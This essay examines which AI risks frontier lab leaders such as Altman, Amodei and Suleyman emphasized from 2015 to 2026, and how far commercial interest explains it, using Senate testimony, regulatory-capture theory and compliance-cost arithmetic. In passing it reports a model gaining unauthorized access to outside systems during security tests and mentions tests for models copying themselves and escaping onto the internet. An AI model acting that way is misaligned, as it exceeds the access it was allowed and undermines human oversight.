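# Which AI risks lab leaders emphasize, and how far the choice follows commercial interest

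## The question, the companies and three explanations

The leaders of frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, often warn the public about the technology they sell. In May 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and all three companies continued to develop AI. In November 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability. Abhijith M B pointed out in *Really, really nervous* (2026) that Microsoft was meanwhile adding AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, to Windows 11. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's prospectus for investors to mean that AI that improves AI is the core of the company's business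 plan.

AI lab leaders emphasize different risks. One talks about losing control of machines, another about China, and a third about jobs, and one person's emphasis can change a lot in a few years. Critics suspect that commercial interests drive these choices, since warning that a product is dangerous can make it sound powerful, and safety rules may burden small competitors most. Defenders answer that several of these leaders were worried before they had anything to sell, and both sides could be right.

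### The companies and where their money comes from

Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT subscriptions and charges other companies to use its models. Its annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) is $50 billion, according to Mills (2026), *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. Business customers' share of revenue passed half in the third quarter of 2026, if the figures are right in Blake (2026), *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*.

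Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, leans much further toward corporate buyers. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* estimates that they bring in roughly 80% of its revenue. Revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times that of the same period in 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Nearly half of it comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three companies that also compete with Anthropic. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*) and raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is therefore now also addressing public shareholders when he talks about the technology.

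Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and ran it until August 2026. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) describes his departure from that job as part of a restructuring that followed model delays and several prominent exits. He is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent, Alphabet, while Koray Kavukcuoglu runs the lab as senior vice president, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising and a growing share from cloud computing, so its lab does not have to support itself by selling models. Meta, run by Mark Zuckerberg, depends even more on advertising. Alexandr Wang leads its AI work. Microsoft sells software and cloud computing, and has been a major investor in OpenAI since 2019. Suleyman, its AI chief, also co-founded DeepMind.

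Elon Musk's position is the oddest, because he has warned about AI for over a decade and may now be leasing computing power to two of the labs he competes with. His rocket company, SpaceX, owns xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026), and went public in June 2026. SpaceX's AI revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter, more than its Starlink satellite service took in, according to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. AI brings in more than half of the company's revenue, according to Rogers (2026), in *SpaceX’s AI segment now drives more than half its revenue*. Some of that money comes from Grok and the coding tool Cursor, which SpaceX bought, and some comes from leasing out computing power. Gerut also lists reported deals with Anthropic and Google.

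### Four families of risk

Catastrophic risk is the danger of mass harm from misuse of AI or loss of human control over it. Suleyman's remark about AI improving AI falls in this category, because a system that speeds up its own development could advance faster than its overseers can check it.

Geopolitical risk is the danger that a rival state, usually China, gains an advantage through AI. Altman raised this risk in the *Washington Post* in July 2024, describing a choice between a future shaped by the United States and its allies and one shaped by authoritarian governments.

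Labor displacement means the loss of jobs or pay because AI does the work. By June 2026, Suleyman had publicly reversed an earlier claim on this and was saying that AI would automate mundane tasks but would not take over white-collar jobs in the next 18 months (Okemwa, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*).

Concentration of power covers cases where AI gives a few companies, people or governments control that others cannot check. This risk may appear in the labs' own ownership. Outside investors provided most of Anthropic's funding, but its seven founders keep 50.1% of the votes in the listed company, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026).

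Some risks fit more than one family. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model that could help design a weapon, a speaker could classify the theft under catastrophe or rivalry, and listeners could infer something from that choice about the remedy the speaker has in mind.

### From the choice of danger to the money

Communication researchers call this kind of choice framing. Robert Entman defined it in 1993 as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more prominent, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment and a remedy. In AI, risk framing means choosing which danger to stress, what cause to give for it and what response to recommend.

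People can frame the same event in several ways. According to Nolan, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that one of its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. Someone worried about catastrophe could describe this as an AI escaping its limits and ask for compulsory testing. Someone focused on China could say that Beijing will soon have the same tool and ask for tighter export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips abroad. An economist might say that software can now do part of a security engineer's job. A critic of corporate power could point out that a private company decided when to tell the public. None of them needs to say anything false, so showing that a warning serves the person who gives it does not show that the warning is wrong.

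The remedy is the part of a frame that affects a company's income. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that an industry typically acquires its own regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture. In the classic version, established firms welcome strict rules such as licensing because the rules keep newcomers out. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies the idea to technology law. He argues that the public rarely gets its way because a badly designed rule brings large gains to a few organized companies and only a small loss to each other person. He concludes that laws written early in a technology's life tend to entrench incumbents, and he would rely mostly on general law on fraud, contracts and injury.

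Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, use a wider definition of capture that suits this subject better. They define it as industry influence that produces a policy outcome against the public interest. Lobbying to weaken a rule can therefore count, though lobbying for a good rule does not. The policy experts they interviewed in early 2024 mostly feared rules that were too weak. A chief executive who says AI is dangerous and asks for licensing, and one who says China is catching up and asks to be left alone, could both be steering policy toward their own companies. Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some people who allege capture when the charge suits their own business. Their examples include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Yann LeCun, then at Meta.

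A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how in 1983, calling the strategy "raising rivals' costs". A firm gains from a burden on the whole market if the burden raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own cost per unit. No rival has to go bankrupt, and the firm never has to sell at a loss. Suppose a large lab sells a unit of AI service for $10 and spends $6 to provide it, earning $4. A new licensing rule adds $1 to its costs and $3 to those of its smaller rivals. The rivals raise their prices, and the market price settles at $12. The large lab now earns $12 minus $7, or $5 a unit, so its total profit rises as long as it keeps more than four fifths of its old sales.

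Compliance costs often weigh more heavily on small companies, because a team of lawyers and testers costs about the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a million. Legislators can remove this advantage for large companies by exempting small developers. Whether an AI rule raises rivals' costs therefore depends on its terms, and a big company's support for it is weak evidence either way.

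Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked on regulation inside the US government, added a political explanation in an article the same year. His example was the ban on Sunday liquor sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, did well when the legal shops closed. The two groups didn't need to meet or even like each other. The Baptists supplied an argument that politicians could repeat in public, and the bootleggers had a reason to make sure it succeeded. In AI the roles are harder to tell apart, because the same company, and quite possibly the same person, can play both.

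### Strategy, conviction and audience

Three explanations compete for the pattern of warnings.

Under the strategy explanation, a leader stresses a danger because its remedy helps the company. The remedy might burden competitors, bring in public money, hold off a stricter law or make the product sound impressive. The leader may well believe what he says, but he chooses which of his beliefs to stress based on what benefits the company.

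If conviction explains the choice, leaders emphasize the risks that frighten them most. The best evidence for this usually comes from early statements. Altman wrote in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He had less to gain from saying so then than he would have later, though he still had something to gain because he was about to found an AI company.

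Adaptation to the audience is the least sinister of the three explanations and perhaps the most neglected. People talk to senators about national security and to economists about jobs. Anthropic's prospectus shows how hard such adaptation can be to judge. Nolan found the document "slightly surreal" for setting a coming "age of miracles" beside "existential risks to society", with about 94 of its 300-odd pages devoted to risk factors. Mowshowitz had the opposite complaint. He thought it mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated the problem of controlling AI as ordinary engineering and was written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. Nolan was comparing the prospectus with other companies' filings, while Mowshowitz, who thinks the danger is grave, was comparing it with what Anthropic says elsewhere. Mowshowitz's comparison is more useful for judging adaptation. But securities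 law pushes any company to list what could go wrong, and lawyers do much of the writing, so a prospectus is poor evidence of what a company's chief executive emphasizes when he is free to choose.

All three explanations can apply to one person, because they answer somewhat different questions. Conviction may explain why Amodei worries about catastrophe at all. Strategy may explain why he backs one bill and opposes another when both address that worry, and the audience may explain why he puts it mildly to fund managers. The three also blend over time. A leader who repeats a useful argument for years can come to believe it, and then no outsider could separate the belief from the interest that encouraged it, and the leader might not be able to either.

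### When words and interest match

A warning can match a commercial interest for several reasons other than the interest having caused it. Commentators often stop looking too early, once they have found a match.

Leaders' beliefs about risk may have shaped their companies' business. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety and then built a company with a reputation for caution, which appeals to customers such as banks. Axios credited Anthropic's lead in mid-2026 largely to its early focus on such customers. If the worry came first and the business model developed from it, the risks Anthropic's leaders emphasize would closely match its commercial interest today even if they hadn't chosen them for that reason.

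Technical progress can also raise both a company's revenue and its leaders' alarm, because better models sell better and can do more damage. Anthropic's revenue grew more than tenfold in a year in which its models became able to break into real computer systems. Even someone with no commercial stake would have sounded more alarmed at the end of that year than at the start.

A subtler explanation is selection. Investors and boards choose whom to fund and whom to keep. If they favor people whose honest opinions suit the business, the industry will end up with leaders who sincerely hold commercially useful views. Commercial interest would then explain who leads the companies, but not why each leader holds those views.

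The last difficulty is that these companies have so many interests that an analyst can find one to fit nearly any statement. Microsoft competes with Anthropic and also takes Anthropic's customers through its marketplace. If Suleyman stresses danger, a critic can say he wants rules that only a very large company could afford, and if he plays it down, the critic can say he wants no rules. Commercial interest doesn't explain his choice if it would fit either one. The analyst therefore needs to state what each explanation would lead one to expect before checking what the leaders said.

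### Four tests

One test is whether a leader's emphasis shifts when the company's interests change but the evidence about AI stays roughly the same, such as when the company restructures, lists its shares or faces a new bill. A shift at such a moment suggests that commercial interest played a part. Hassabis is a small case of this kind, since he gave up the daily running of a lab in August 2026 but stayed with the same parent company. The test is limited because the evidence about AI rarely stays the same for long.

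Another approach is to compare business models. Zuckerberg and Amodei can read the same research, but Zuckerberg's company sells advertising and Amodei's sells models to other companies. If the source of a company's income influences which risks its leader emphasizes, leaders of companies with similar business models should emphasize similar risks. There are only about half a dozen companies to compare, so one leader's strong personality can obscure the pattern.

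A third comparison keeps the speaker fixed and changes the listeners, setting testimony beside essays, interviews and investor documents from about the same date.

The remaining test is what leaders give up, rather than what they say. A costly signal is an act that supports a stated belief because someone who did not hold the belief would lose a lot by doing it. Forgoing revenue is one example. Another may be admitting embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's, depending on what they can publish. Microsoft keeps shipping agents, but that alone does not show that Suleyman is insincere. A company that stops alone falls behind its competitors and may not reduce the danger, so a frightened leader might keep going and ask for a rule that binds everyone, but so might a cynical leader who knows the rule will not be adopted.

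| Test | If strategy drives emphasis | If conviction drives it | If the audience drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests change, evidence does not | Emphasis moves with the new interest | Emphasis stays where it was | Emphasis moves only if the listeners change too |
| Business models differ | Leaders with similar income stress similar dangers | Differences follow personal history and often predate the company | Differences follow the listeners each leader usually faces |
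| Audiences differ | Emphasis varies with what each audience can give the company | The same main danger appears everywhere, though the tone may vary | Emphasis varies with what each audience already cares about |
| Costly acts | Acts are cheap, or cost rivals more | The leader accepts real losses, even when few people notice | Acts appear where an audience demands them |

Strategy and adaptation are the hardest pair to tell apart. A senator who cares about China can also grant subsidies, so either explanation would account for lab leaders talking about China in the Senate. The two are easier to distinguish when the audience has nothing to give, as at a technical conference abroad, or would rather hear something else.

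A company's sacrifices are also weaker evidence of conviction than they may seem, because a reputation for conviction is commercially valuable. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that many employees had joined for its safety mission, and that morale could fall and people could leave if they felt the company was not living up to it. A company in that position recovers part of what it sacrifices by keeping engineers who might otherwise leave.

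## How the emphasis changed from 2015 to 2026

Between 2015 and 2022, the dangers AI lab leaders described were mostly those of superhuman machines that did not yet exist. In 2023 they warned of extinction, and some of them asked the government for licensing. In 2024 they described a contest between democracies and autocracies, and by 2025 they were describing a race with China. In 2026 they again emphasized catastrophe. These periods overlap, and the leaders didn't all change their emphasis at the same time. Altman changed his emphasis the most, and his change is the easiest to document because he testified to the US Senate in May 2023 and again in May 2025.

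### The founding years

Altman followed his 2015 blog post about the greatest threat to humanity with a second, less quoted one. In it he argued that governments should regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence, monitor progress toward it and require safeguards.

In December 2015 Sam Altman launched OpenAI as a nonprofit with Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others. According to Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Brockman told a Senate hearing the next year that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across many fields, was probably 10 to 100 years away. Few senators were likely to set up an agency for a technology that might be a century away.

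OpenAI's business changed faster in these years than its warnings did. In 2018 it published a charter promising to stop competing with, and start helping, another safety-minded project if that project came close to AGI first. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm and accepted a billion dollars from Microsoft. It also held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for most of that year because of worries about fake news and spam, so even its early warnings were not all about superhuman machines.

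### 2023: licensing and extinction

ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and gave the lab leaders an audience. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Musk signed it, as did Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, who put the number of signatories at about 27,000 by mid-May.

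Altman proposed another remedy on May 16, when he appeared with Marcus and an IBM executive, Christina Montgomery, at a hearing recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) called regulation of AI essential. He asked the government to consider licensing or registering models above some threshold of ability, with testing inside and outside the company before release. He also wanted experts to keep the safety standards up to date and countries to coordinate their licensing.

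He mostly discussed ordinary dangers in that statement, with sections on privacy, children's safety, false answers, disinformation, hacking and the labor market. He came closest to discussing catastrophe when he promised to test models for abilities that could destabilize public safety and national security.

Altman went further when senators questioned him. John Kennedy, a Republican, asked each witness what rules they would make. Altman said he would create an agency to license any project above a certain level of capability and revoke licenses when necessary. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape onto the internet, and independent auditors would verify the results. He suggested to another senator that the ability to help create new biological agents would be a good threshold. Small companies and open-source projects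 would face lighter rules. He told Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for the approach to AGI, which might take a long time, and not for what models could already do.

Altman was vaguer about the danger itself. Richard Blumenthal, the chair, read out the 2015 line about the threat to humanity's existence, suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman answered about jobs. Marcus then pointed out that jobs were not Altman's worst fear and that Altman hadn't said what was. Only then did Altman say he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways. If he was using the hearing to advertise a terrifying product, he passed up an easy opportunity. His reticence fits better with the view that he was adapting to his audience, since Blumenthal had just said that job losses were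 his own biggest nightmare.

Altman already raised China in his 2023 testimony. When Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency, Altman first answered that it might slow American companies until "China or somebody else makes faster progress". He had also called for democratic values and US leadership in his written statement. These were the two themes of his later message, but at the time he emphasized them much less than the case for oversight.

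Two weeks later, on May 30, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the statement on extinction. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Other signatories included Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Meta's leaders did not sign, and LeCun dismissed the danger.

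The one-sentence statement did not include a proposal for a license, pause or treaty, so people who disagreed completely about what to do could all sign it. The academics who signed are decent evidence that the industry did not invent the fear, because many of them had nothing to sell. Signing required little of the executives. Hassabis did outline a remedy that October, when he compared the risk to climate change and proposed an international body modeled on the UN's climate science panel.

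Amodei was more concrete than either of them when he testified to the same Senate subcommittee on July 25, 2023. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Senate Judiciary Committee Continues Series of AI Hearings* (2023), he separated the near-term problem of bias from longer-term risks to humanity, and singled out the risk that AI could make it easier for malicious people to build biological weapons. He thought this could happen within two or three years. He asked Congress to secure the AI supply chain and to have the most powerful models tested with government funding.

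The other witnesses that day were Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, both of whom had signed the extinction statement. In the forum post *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, an observer remarked on how much of the session dealt with existential risk. That focus was almost inevitable with those witnesses, so the tone of the hearing is weak evidence of Amodei's own priorities. His requests are better evidence. He wanted the supply chain secured because testing American models does little good if a hostile state can steal them or buy the chips to build its own. He had linked catastrophic risk to geopolitics a year before most of the industry did.

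### 2024: democracies against autocracies

Altman's *Washington Post* article of July 2024 marks the change fairly well. He had shifted from asking whether anyone could control AI to asking which governments would. He called for better security at the labs, a great deal of new infrastructure, a clear policy on exports and foreign investment, and new international norms. He still mentioned an international body like the one that inspects nuclear programs, an idea he had also raised with the Senate in 2023, but he had dropped domestic licensing.

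Amodei took a similar position in October 2024 in a mostly hopeful essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in AI by securing its supply chain, growing quickly and denying adversaries advanced chips, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits. This was less of a change for him, since he had already called for a secure supply chain in 2023.

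Zuckerberg discussed the same contest in the week of Altman's article but reached the opposite conclusion about products. He argued that the United States and its allies would do best with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Meta gave such models away, while OpenAI then kept its best ones closed. Each man argued that the free world needed roughly what his company already made, though either could still have been right about China.

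### 2025: the race

Altman's second hearing, held by the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8, 2025, was titled "Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation". By then the labs had sent the White House policy submissions that focused on competition with China.

In his written statement, Altman said that the future would be bright only if an American-led AI "prevails over an authoritarian one". He gave safety one short paragraph, in which he wrote that AGI had to be safe to reach its potential, that it would create new risks, and that OpenAI tested its models relentlessly by attacking them. He asked for chips, training data, energy and supercomputers, and wrote that "Infrastructure is destiny". The statement contains no request for licensing, an agency or outside audits. He also promoted a new OpenAI program that would help foreign governments build data centers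 if they invested in Stargate, the company's $500 billion construction project with Oracle and SoftBank.

He also wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. In 2023 he had wanted licensing because AGI might come, perhaps after a long time. Oddly, he no longer asked for it in 2025, when he thought AGI was less than four years away.

The best-known moment came in the questioning, which Lima-Strong (2025) published in full in *Transcript*. Ted Cruz, the chair, asked how harmful it would be to the race if America copied Europe and created a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process". Altman said he thought it would be disastrous. In his introduction, Lima-Strong describes this as a reply to proposals that developers vet their systems before release. That is broader than what Cruz asked, because a company can test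 its own model without waiting for a permit. Altman praised outside testing later in the same session. Most of his explanation for his answer to Cruz was about training data, chip factories and the danger of setting technical standards too early, rather than permits.

Brian Schatz, a Democrat, objected that nobody on the committee was proposing European-style approval, and asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said it wasn't. He said some policy was good but it could easily go too far, and he had become more afraid of that as he learned more about how the world works. He also agreed with Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on risk. The other three witnesses said the country needed its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to set AI standards, while Altman said this wasn't needed but could be helpful.

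In 2023 Altman described an agency that could stop a release and shut a project down. In 2025 the most he would describe to senators was a single light-touch federal framework in place of fifty state ones. Schatz gave him a clear chance to say which kind of approval he still favored, and he didn't take it. Altman never told the senators that AI should go unregulated, and he didn't strictly contradict himself, because a person can want a light license and oppose a heavy one.

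### What else had changed between the hearings

The party in power in Washington had changed. In 2023 support for oversight came from both parties, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, pressed Altman hardest to endorse licensing. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. Cruz opened the May hearing with an attack on audits and risk assessments, and complained that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such paternalism. Altman, who was there as a witness, was a prominent example. He needed permits, power lines and favorable export rules from this government, so he had good reason not to bring up his earlier licensing proposal.

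The questions also differed, and both of Altman's famous answers were replies to leading ones. Graham asked whether these tools should need a license, and Altman said yes. Cruz asked about a heavy-handed approach, and Altman said it would be disastrous. But the questions can't explain the whole change, because Altman's written statements changed too, and he drafted them before any senator spoke. He asked for licensing in the first and left it out of the second.

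Some of the evidence had moved in Altman's favor. ChatGPT had grown to more than 500 million weekly users without a disaster, and he argued that false answers had become much rarer. He also used Europe as an example of the drawbacks of regulation, telling senators about a standing joke inside OpenAI that each new feature was great but "not available in the EU". The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong model in January 2025, which might explain the new emphasis on China. But Altman called the model "not a huge deal" when Cruz asked about it, though he did think the American lead was small.

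Evidence of danger had grown over the same period. In 2023 Altman suggested requiring a license for models that could help create new biological agents. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. This is a lower threshold, because a known threat is easier to copy than a new one is to invent, but the models were getting nearer to the kind of danger he had named.

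OpenAI's interests had also changed. In 2023 Altman told Kennedy that he held no equity in the company, and his written statement stressed that a nonprofit controlled it and capped investors' profits. By 2025 OpenAI was trying to finance one of the largest construction projects in the world. Three days before the hearing, it had announced a new plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a form that makes it easier to raise money. When Altman argued at the hearing that American companies had to win with products as well as chips, he conceded that he was "talking my book a little bit", a trader's phrase for recommending what you already own.

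Politics, evidence and interests all changed between the two hearings, so comparing them isn't a clean test of motive. Altman's new stress on infrastructure and China fits every explanation. Conviction explains his record up to 2023 well, because he had wanted government regulation since before OpenAI existed. It doesn't explain his silence on licensing in 2025 as well, since by his own estimate the systems he had wanted to license were close. His stated reason, that he had learned to fear overregulation, may be sincere, but he gave it just when Washington wanted to hear it.

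Microsoft's similar shift makes a purely personal change of mind less likely. In May 2023 its president, Brad Smith, published a policy plan that included a new agency and licenses for the most capable models. At the 2025 hearing he warned Congress to be very careful about requiring approval before release, because it would slow innovation. Executives of two closely linked companies had therefore changed their positions in the same way over the same two years. Either shared interests or a shared reading of the new government would explain that.

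Amodei also began asking for less regulation, though he kept talking about catastrophe. In a June 2025 *New York Times* article, he opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws that Republicans in Congress had proposed. Altman had told Cruz that he wasn't sure what a ten-year "learning period" meant but that a single light-touch federal approach sounded great. Amodei asked for a federal rule requiring companies to publish how they test for serious risks and what they do about them. This was much less than the government-backed testing he had requested in 2023.

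### What OpenAI published in the meantime

Hearings are rare and senators choose the subject, so a company's ordinary writing is a useful comparison. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 of its research publications, dating from December 2015 to July 2025. They counted each term by year, treating related words such as "safe", "safety" and "safely" as one term. The counts below are for the web articles only.

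| Term | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

On OpenAI's website, use of the word "safe" rose almost elevenfold between 2022 and 2024, and use of "risk" rose more than eightfold. Both peaked in 2024, the year of Altman's article about democracy and autocracy. If the monthly rate for early 2025 had held all year, "safe" would have reached about 550 uses and "risk" about 340, fewer than in 2024 but still far more than in 2022. The website thus still used safety language often in the same months that OpenAI's chief executive was telling Congress about a race, which suggests that the company adapted its emphasis to its audience.

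The counts support few conclusions beyond this. Wilfley and colleagues did not adjust them for the volume of text, and OpenAI may have published far more in 2024 than in 2022. A word alone is also weak evidence of which danger the writer had in mind, since "safety" covers both a filter for children and a test for bioweapons. Most of the 143 mentions of "policy" in 2017, for example, had nothing to do with government, because in machine learning a policy is the rule by which a program picks its next action. The nine terms in the study's main yearly table also include none for China, democracy or jobs, so nobody can use the table to date the turn toward geopolitics.

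Wilfley and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion. They argue that OpenAI absorbed ethics into a narrower vocabulary of safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and they see this as ethics-washing, the use of moral language for reputation instead of as a limit on conduct. They are right that OpenAI rarely uses the word. It occurs in 16 of the 424 web articles, usually once and in passing, and one of the heaviest users is an announcement about a new compliance officer whose previous job title contained it. Among 180 research publications they checked, 31 used it, and two of the three that used it most had outside co-authors. (The 30 publications in their final collection are those that mention ethics and that readers can reach through OpenAI's website.)

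The yearly figures don't show a retreat, though. "Ethics" never appeared in the web articles from 2015 to 2018 and peaked at seven mentions in 2024, so OpenAI can't have dropped a vocabulary it had hardly used. Even a perfect count would show only what the company chose to write about, and any of the three explanations could account for that choice.

### The return of catastrophe in 2026

At the start of the year, Amodei published another long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which was much darker than the one from 2024. It covered AI systems that turn against people, terrorists with biological weapons, governments or companies that use AI to seize power, and mass unemployment. Rivalry with China remained on his list of risks, but the list was now longer. He still demanded export controls on chips and supported laws that make companies disclose their risks.

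Others followed later in the year. In essays from September and November, lab leaders raised the question of slowing down, and in November Suleyman remarked on AI that improves AI.

In 2025 Altman asked for less oversight as the models grew more capable. This time the warnings increased along with the evidence of risk, including the break-in Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus. That makes the renewed warnings easier to explain without a commercial motive, though Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares that year.

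The table below lists the risk each company's leaders stressed most and their main request to governments. All of them also mentioned other risks.

| Period | Company | Leading risk | Main policy request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2022 | OpenAI | Superhuman AI that people can't control | Government monitoring and safeguards (Altman, before OpenAI's launch) |
| 2023 | OpenAI | Serious harm from very capable future models | A licensing agency, tests before release, independent audits |
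| 2023 | Anthropic | Biological weapons, then wider risks to humanity | Government-funded testing, secure supply chains |
| 2023 | Google DeepMind | Extinction | An international scientific body |
| 2024 | OpenAI | Authoritarian control of AI | Infrastructure, lab security, export policy, international norms |
| 2024 | Anthropic | Autocracies gaining the lead | A coalition of democracies, limits on chip sales |
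| 2024 | Meta | Falling behind China | Freedom to release open-weight models |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Losing the race to China | Energy, chips and permits, one light federal framework |
| 2025 | Microsoft | Losing foreign markets to China | Simpler export rules, faster permits, training for workers |
| 2025 | Anthropic | Catastrophic misuse, alongside Chinese competition | Compulsory disclosure of safety testing, export controls |
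| 2026 | Anthropic | Loss of control, biological weapons and seizure of power | Disclosure laws, export controls |

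## Catastrophic risk and rules that burden rivals

Lab leaders who warn of catastrophe usually also ask for regulation, and some critics think they give the warnings in order to get it. They argue that frightening predictions make the public want regulation, and that compliance costs then hurt small companies most, leaving the company that gave the warning with fewer competitors.

The charge comes from both sides of American politics. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI czar and now co-chairs his science and technology council, called Anthropic's latest plan obvious "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). On the left, Noah (*There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, 2026) thought Trump was foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

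The argument can fail at any step. A warning may not lead to a law, a law may exempt small companies, and a lab may lobby against the kind of rule that its own warnings made popular. The companies' actions on particular bills are therefore better evidence than their statements about danger.

### How a fixed cost falls on different companies

Suppose an AI safety law costs every developer $30 million a year. A company with annual revenue of $30 billion, about the scale Anthropic reached in 2026, pays 0.1% of its revenue. A company with revenue of $100 million pays 30%. If the smaller company had a 10% profit margin, the law turns its $10 million profit into a $20 million loss. The company then has to raise prices, find investors who will cover the loss or sell itself, perhaps to one of the large labs.

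Legislators can change this result by choosing who has to comply. The table shows the same $30 million cost under three versions of the law.

| Company's revenue | Law covers everyone | Law starts at $500 million in revenue | Law starts at a set amount of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 0.1% of revenue | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $600 million | 5% | 5% | 5% if its model is above the line, otherwise nothing |
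| $100 million | 30% | Nothing | 30% if its model is above the line, otherwise nothing |

A revenue threshold protects start-ups but moves the problem to medium-sized companies. A company that grows from $490 million to $510 million gains $20 million in sales and takes on $30 million in costs, so it might prefer to stay below the threshold for a while. Legislators can reduce this effect by adding duties in stages.

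A computing threshold works differently because it depends on the model, not the company. Laws usually express it in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, the basic calculations a chip performs during training. A chip that sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second needs about 7 million hours to perform 10<sup>25</sup> of them. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the run costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations costs about $140 million, which few start-ups can afford. If the price of computing halved every two years, the smaller run would cost about $3.5 million after four years, and many more companies would cross the threshold even if it stayed the same.

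Large labs also gain little by burdening small companies unless those companies are real competitors. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 thought that talk of regulatory barriers made no sense when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. That cost already keeps most companies from training such models. But a start-up can take business from a frontier lab by selling a cheaper model that does one job well, even if it doesn't match the best model, and the fixed cost of complying with a rule could hurt such a company badly.

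### Sacks's objection

Sacks made two versions of the fixed-cost argument in late 2026. On October 17 he criticized a draft bill, written by Anthropic, that treated any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations as a frontier model. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30, after Amodei published a new appeal for federal legislation, Sacks argued that the proposed threshold was about one-hundredth of the computing used to train the leading models, EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports.

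His second version is about how many models a company has. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", he wrote, especially labs that sell a single family of models. He didn't think the plan could work for the many small custom models that businesses now build. If testing cost $2 million per model, for example, a lab with five models would pay $10 million and a company with fifty custom models would pay $100 million.

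Sacks is right that 10<sup>25</sup> is low. It would cover training runs that cost less than many start-ups raise from investors, and the number of such runs will grow. But the added burden may be smaller than he suggests, because the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the same threshold to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. A developer that sells such a model in Europe already has to test it and report serious incidents. His point about custom models also depends on the wording of the law. Most businesses that customize a model start with someone else's and add only a tiny fraction of the computing used to train it. They would reach the threshold only if the law counted the original developer's computing as theirs.

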